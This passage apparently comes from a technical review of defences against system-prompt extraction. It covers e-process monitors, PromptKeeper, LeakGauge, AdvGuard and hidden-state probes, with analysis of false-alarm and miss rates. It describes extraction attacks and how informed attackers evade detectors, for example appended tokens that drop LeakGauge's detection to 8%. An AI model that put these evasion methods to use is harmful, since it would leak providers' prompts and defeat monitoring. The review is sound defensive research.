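For each of four models, they used 125 benign responses to fix the seven warning events and another 125 to compute the Clopper-Pearson bounds described earlier. Each event then has its own e-process, with the factor

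$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q^+),$$

where A is 1 if the response triggers the event and 0 otherwise, and $q^+$ is the upper bound on its benign rate. (The earlier factors of 4.8 and 0.8 come from λ = 4 and $q^+$ = 0.05.) The monitor chooses λ from earlier responses and sets it to zero unless the event seems to occur more often than $q^+$. It then averages the seven e-processes, which gives another e-process, so nobody has to guess in advance which event will be most informative.

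The monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The calibration has a 0.5% chance of failing. If it succeeds, a benign stream has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

The tests used 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. The e-process flagged no benign streams with any of the four models, while a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous flagged at least 98% of them. Against an attacker who couldn't see the server's random sampling choices, the e-process flagged every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It was much less reliable against a better-informed attacker, who could keep the signal weak. In twelve such settings, it flagged every stream in three and none in six.

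The absence of false alarms in 1,000 streams is weaker evidence than the number of streams suggests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues created the streams by resampling 250 test responses per model, and they note that these aren't independent runs. A test of 250 responses also can't confirm that the limit holds indefinitely. That claim depends on a proof, which assumes that each new benign response triggers each event with a probability of at most $q^+$, given everything that came before. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail if the prompts change or are chosen in reaction to earlier responses.

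Ordinary users would also violate this assumption if the provider monitored individual accounts. In the earlier mixture of 80% prose and 20% code, a cut-off of −0.40 flagged 5% of benign responses overall but about a quarter of the code. A programmer who asks only for code would therefore get flags at about five times the assumed rate. With the factors of 4.8 and 0.8, W would tend to grow and would reach 20 after an average of 15 to 20 responses, although the programmer had done nothing wrong. The provider could use a separate benign rate for each kind of response, or test whether the account's flag rate exceeds the highest of those rates. Testing against the highest rate would protect the programmer, but the monitor would need more flags to raise an alarm about an attacker who asks for prose.

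## How well do leak detectors do in published tests?

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper by attacking it, but they didn't count its missed leaks or false alarms. Their results therefore don't show whether setting α to 0.05 kept missed leaks at or below 5%, as it should. Other researchers have measured false-alarm rates, though mostly for detectors that check the user's query instead of the model's response.

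### PromptKeeper under attack

Jiang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with three collections of system prompts: 79 real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store, 50 that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real GPTs, and 151 from a public list of roles for the model to play, such as food critic. In the first attack, the attacker sends each of the sixteen extraction requests described earlier and treats each response as a guess at the system prompt. The second attack, also described earlier, reconstructs the prompt from 64 answers to ordinary questions.

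The main score is the cosine similarity between the guess and the real prompt, on a scale from −100 to 100. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. These are the average scores for the real GPT Store prompts.

| Defense | Llama, extraction requests | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
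| None | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Telling the model to keep the prompt secret | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Having GPT-3.5 rewrite suspicious queries | 89.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Regenerating responses whose embedding is close to the prompt's | 78.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| No prompt in the context | 73.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

The last row gives the attacker's score when there is no prompt to steal, so only the attacker's advantage over that score reflects leakage. Against extraction requests, PromptKeeper removed all of this advantage on Llama and nearly all of it on Mistral, where the attacker scored 74.0, compared with 73.5 for no prompt. Against ordinary questions, it removed about 75% of the advantage on Llama and 59% on Mistral.

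The other two collections show the same pattern. The next table gives the share of the attacker's advantage that remained under PromptKeeper, this time measured by word overlap between the guess and the prompt.

| Prompts | Llama, extraction | Mistral, extraction | Llama, ordinary | Mistral, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GPTs | 1% | 1% | 22% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 2% | 2% | 15% | 20% |
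| Roles | 6% | 10% | 14% | 33% |

PromptKeeper's score probably explains much of the difference between the two attacks. An assistant that describes what it can do mostly uses its own words, so M is lower than for a copied instruction and the response is more likely to pass the test and be sent. It's also unclear that a provider would want full protection here, since a shop's assistant needs to be able to tell customers what it helps with.

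The comparison with the embedding filter is less informative than it looks because Jiang and colleagues set the filter's threshold from the average similarity of responses written without the prompt, not from a chosen error rate. The two detectors may therefore have had quite different false-alarm rates. The filter's embedding model was also trained mainly on English text, and the filter tended to miss translations of the prompt.

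### What the results suggest about α

An average can stay low even if a few leaks get through whole. For Llama and the real prompts, BLEU, which scores shared phrases from 0 to 100, averaged 1.2 under PromptKeeper, with a reported spread of 4.9, and 0.3 with no prompt, with a spread of 0.5. (Jiang and colleagues call the spread a standard error, but with 79 prompts and a mean of 1.2, a standard error couldn't exceed about 1.2, so it must be a standard deviation.) A spread of 4.9 around a mean of 1.2 implies a few high scores among many near zero, which is what missed leaks would produce. If 3% of the undefended responses had got through and the replacements had scored like prompt-free responses, the average would have been about 1.2.

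That result is consistent with a missed-leak rate below 5% but doesn't establish it. Some undefended responses leak nothing, so 3% of responses is not the same as 3% of leaks. The replacement responses also come from a model with a dummy prompt, which an extraction request can make it recite. A recited dummy prompt probably resembles the real prompt more than a prompt-free answer does, which would raise the scores even if the real prompt didn't leak. The same uncertainties apply to Mistral with the role prompts, where 10% of the attacker's advantage in word overlap remained. That remainder could reflect a missed-leak rate above 5% or only the dummy prompt's similarity to the real ones.

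Jiang and colleagues also tried different values of α, and say that raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 improved adherence to the prompt "at a mild cost of defense effectiveness". At α = 0.5, the test should miss up to half of all leaks. If it had missed half, the average similarity for Llama under extraction requests would have been about 82, worse than the embedding filter's 78.7. That would be more than a mild loss, so the realised missed-leak rate was probably well below the nominal 50%. One possible reason is that more than half of the sixteen requests were for the model to repeat or spell-check its instructions, and verbatim copies should have a higher M than the translations in the calibration set. An attacker who asked only for loose summaries could raise the missed-leak rate.

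The paper comes closest to measuring false alarms when it measures adherence to the prompt. GPT-4 rated each answer to the prompt-specific questions described earlier from 1 to 10. Replacing more answers should lower the average rating, but we can't tell from it how many answers PromptKeeper replaced. If original answers average 8 and the overall average is 7.6, PromptKeeper could have replaced 10% of the answers with ones that average 4, or 40% with ones that average 7. The questions are much harder than ordinary traffic, because GPT-4 chose them to expose a missing prompt.

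In a smaller experiment, the secret was a 100-word limit on email drafts. The attacker asked the model to repeat a sentence stating the limit, trying guesses from 20 to 200. When the service withheld flagged responses, it withheld those with guesses near 100 and repeated the others, whatever the value of α. This revealed the limit more clearly than one would expect, since M tends to be high for any copied guess. When the service regenerated flagged responses instead, it repeated every guess. This supports regenerating over refusing, but a test on one prompt provides little evidence about error rates on others.

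Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested PromptKeeper independently, as one of seven defenses, in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. PromptKeeper and two defenses that replace the prompt's text with learned vectors protected prompts better than added instructions did, but made the applications less usable. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, report a good balance between protection and adherence. Frequent false alarms could explain the loss of usability, but a usability score doesn't measure how frequent they were, so this test doesn't check α either. Yang and colleagues also attacked 1,200 public applications and got more than 80% to leak their system prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against doing so, which is consistent with the poor results for such instructions in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

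### Judging the query before the model answers

Error rates are better documented for detectors that classify queries. A false alarm is then a benign query that the detector flags, and a miss is an attack that it doesn't flag, whether or not the attack would have worked. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of detectors that classify responses, because a failed extraction attempt counts as an attack for a query detector but as a response that discloses nothing for a response detector.

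*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeakGauge, which estimates how likely a model is to disclose its prompt. It appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and records the log-probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network with one layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a risk score. The model doesn't have to generate any text, and the check took about 10 milliseconds in the paper's tests on Llama-3.1 8B.

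Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge on eleven open models ranging from 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained the small network on some system prompts and attacks and kept 30% of each for testing. In the hardest test, both the prompt and the attack were new. At a 5% false alarm rate, LeakGauge detected between 87.1% of attacks (on Qwen3-235B) and 96.6% (on GLM-5.2). When the hidden text was a set of retrieved documents instead of a system prompt, it detected at least 94.6%.

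LeakGauge's "detection at 5% false positives" is a point on the ROC curve for the test data. It uses whatever threshold flags 5% of the benign test queries, not one set in advance to guarantee that rate. The hardest test had 1,472 benign examples, of which about 74 lie above the 5% threshold. Only one or two would lie above a 0.1% threshold, so the test provides almost no information about how LeakGauge would perform at that rate.

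Nayan and colleagues report results for AdvGuard, which looks for related queries within a session. It caught 91.1% to 100% of attacks across four families, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.4% across five kinds of benign traffic. When they trained it on three attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. The difference between 0 and 3.4% shows how much a measured false alarm rate depends on the benign traffic in the test. A sixth kind of traffic could produce a rate above 3.4%.

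The third approach is to read the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in such a vector, to predict from the end of the query whether the model would leak. They ran 44 attacks against 212 system prompts and generated 17 responses for each pair, one by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, and 16 by sampling. They counted a pair as a leak if any response leaked. GPT-4o leaked for 37% of the pairs, but roughly half of these would have looked safe if the researchers had generated only the greedy response.

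In a test with translation and encoding attacks, the probe caught 89.1% of the leaking inputs, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct. There were 1,026 leaking inputs and 3,850 others, so the probe wrongly flagged about 90 of the others, or 2.3%. But the 3,850 include at least 458 failed attacks, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary queries could be anywhere from zero, if all the wrong flags fell on failed attacks, to about 2.7%, if none did. The 91.0% also depends on how common leaks are, and about a fifth of the test inputs leaked. If one input in 10,000 leaked, as in the earlier example, about 0.4% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

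Dong and colleagues chose the threshold that performed best on validation data, so the 2.3% resulted from that choice rather than from a limit they set in advance.

### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

A detector can learn to recognize the attacks in its training data without learning what makes them attacks. Zhang and colleagues show this by replacing the added sentence in LeakGauge with the log-probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for system prompts, averaged over the eleven models.

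| Test data | With the added sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompts, known attacks | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New prompts, known attacks | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Known prompts, new attacks | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| New prompts, new attacks | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The two versions perform almost equally well on known attacks. On new attacks, the version without the sentence loses almost half of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), and on Llama 4 Scout its AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.56. Testing only on new system prompts would not have revealed this problem.

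Even detectors that catch new attacks may depend on familiar words, since most extraction requests mention instructions, prompts or repetition. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that linear probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most telling words were removed. Those probes looked for malicious intent in general, so the result doesn't directly apply to prompt leakage, but it does suggest testing leak detectors on benign queries that sound like attacks.

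Zhang and colleagues did this with 550 requests, such as asking the model to keep the exact wording of a pasted email. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of them on Llama-3.1 8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2. A different added sentence, "The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt", lowered the rate on GLM-5.2 to 9.6% but raised it on Llama to 8.9%. The benign queries in the main test were factual questions from a public dataset, which seldom sound like extraction requests. A provider whose users often edit or translate documents should therefore expect a higher rate of false alarms than in the main test, unless it sets the threshold on its own traffic.

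An attacker who knows the detector can evade it far more often than one who only invents a new request. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search, with full access to the model, to find 20 tokens to append to each attack. LeakGauge caught 78.2% of the successful leaks when the search was optimized only to extract the prompt, but 8.0% when it was also optimized to lower LeakGauge's score.

Zhang and colleagues added a second network with a differently worded sentence and blocked a query if either network flagged it. This raised the detection rate to 97.6% against an attacker who knew only about the first network. The rate was 75.5% against an attacker who knew about both. But two detectors that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can together flag up to 10% of benign queries, and Zhang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the pair.

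The attacker's search doesn't break a limit on false alarms, because it doesn't change what ordinary users ask. But the 87.1% from the main test doesn't measure how many attacks LeakGauge would catch once attackers had studied it.

### AUROC and low false-alarm rates

Most of these papers lead with AUROC, which averages detection over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. A provider will use only a narrow strip at the left of the curve. Let A be the AUROC and D the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of α. The curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so the strip to the left of α has an area of at most αD, and the rest has an area of at most 1 − α. Therefore

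$$A \le \alpha D + (1-\alpha), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha}.$$

An AUROC of 0.996 guarantees that the detector catches at least 92% of attacks at α = 0.05, and at least 60% at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001 it guarantees nothing. At 0.95, the AUROC guarantees nothing even at α = 0.05. (These are guarantees about the test data only.)

Zhang and colleagues compared LeakGauge with other detectors on Llama-3.1 8B. They trained or configured most of them on one collection of attacks and tested them on another. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are classifiers that use only the query text. Attention Tracker measures how the model distributes its attention over the input.

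| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, as released | 0.838 | 33.3% |
| PIGuard, as released | 0.921 | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard-2, fine-tuned | 0.927 | 85.4% |
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 87.2% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.985 | 93.1% |
| Probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.995 | 94.7% |
| LeakGauge | 0.996 | 96.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the sizes of the gaps differ. The second and third rows are 0.006 apart in AUROC and almost 19 percentage points apart in attacks caught. A higher AUROC can also go with fewer attacks caught. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced LeakGauge's sentence with "The capital of France is Paris." With new prompts and new attacks, this version had an AUROC of 0.822 on Qwen2.5-14B and caught 24.6% of attacks at 5% false alarms. On Qwen3.5-27B, its AUROC was only 0.779, but it caught 60.7%.

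Another control is closer to PromptKeeper because it averages the evidence into a single number. It takes the mean log-likelihood of a sentence promising to produce the system prompt and subtracts that of a stock refusal. On GLM-5.2, with new prompts and attacks, this score had a respectable AUROC of 0.886 but caught only 60.4% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. LeakGauge, which keeps a separate number for each token, caught 96.6%.

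For this control, Zhang and colleagues did fix a threshold in advance, choosing the one that maximized F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the hardest test, the detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of benign queries on GLM-5.2 and 61.8% on Llama-3.1 8B. About half of the examples were attacks, and at that proportion a detector can flag a lot of benign traffic and still get a fair F1. A provider that picks its threshold this way sets no limit on false alarms.

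### A threshold tuned on 200 examples

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) comes closer to the Neyman-Pearson approach because its threshold was chosen to keep false alarms below a target. The paper measures leaks in systems where several language-model agents work together and may pass private data to each other. It uses a language model to judge whether a segment of text discloses a protected fact, even in paraphrase. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose the threshold for the judge's score using 100 leaking and 100 benign segments labeled by an expert.

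| Threshold | False alarms | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.70 | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.72 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 21.3% |

They chose 0.72, the lowest listed threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%. That is the right way to choose it if the limit is on false alarms, but 100 benign segments are too few to support the limit. Five false alarms in 100 segments would give a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 10% on the true rate. The printed false-alarm rates are also odd, because with 100 benign segments each should be a whole percentage.

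El Yagoubi and colleagues report conflicting false-alarm rates for a separate test on 1,000 segments. They first give the judge a rate of 4.8%. In a later comparison on the same test, the judge alone has a rate of 6.2%, and 4.8% is the rate for the full system, which adds two stages of pattern matching. As they describe the system, a segment counts as a leak if any stage flags it. Extra stages can therefore only add false alarms, so the full system can't have a lower rate than the judge alone.

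If the 6.2% figure is correct, the judge missed the target that its threshold was chosen to meet. Even if the correct figure is 4.8%, the test doesn't establish that the true false alarm rate is below 5%. The printed percentages are consistent with 24 false alarms on 500 benign segments, which would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at nearly 7%. All the calibration segments were in English, and El Yagoubi and colleagues warn that other languages may need a different threshold.
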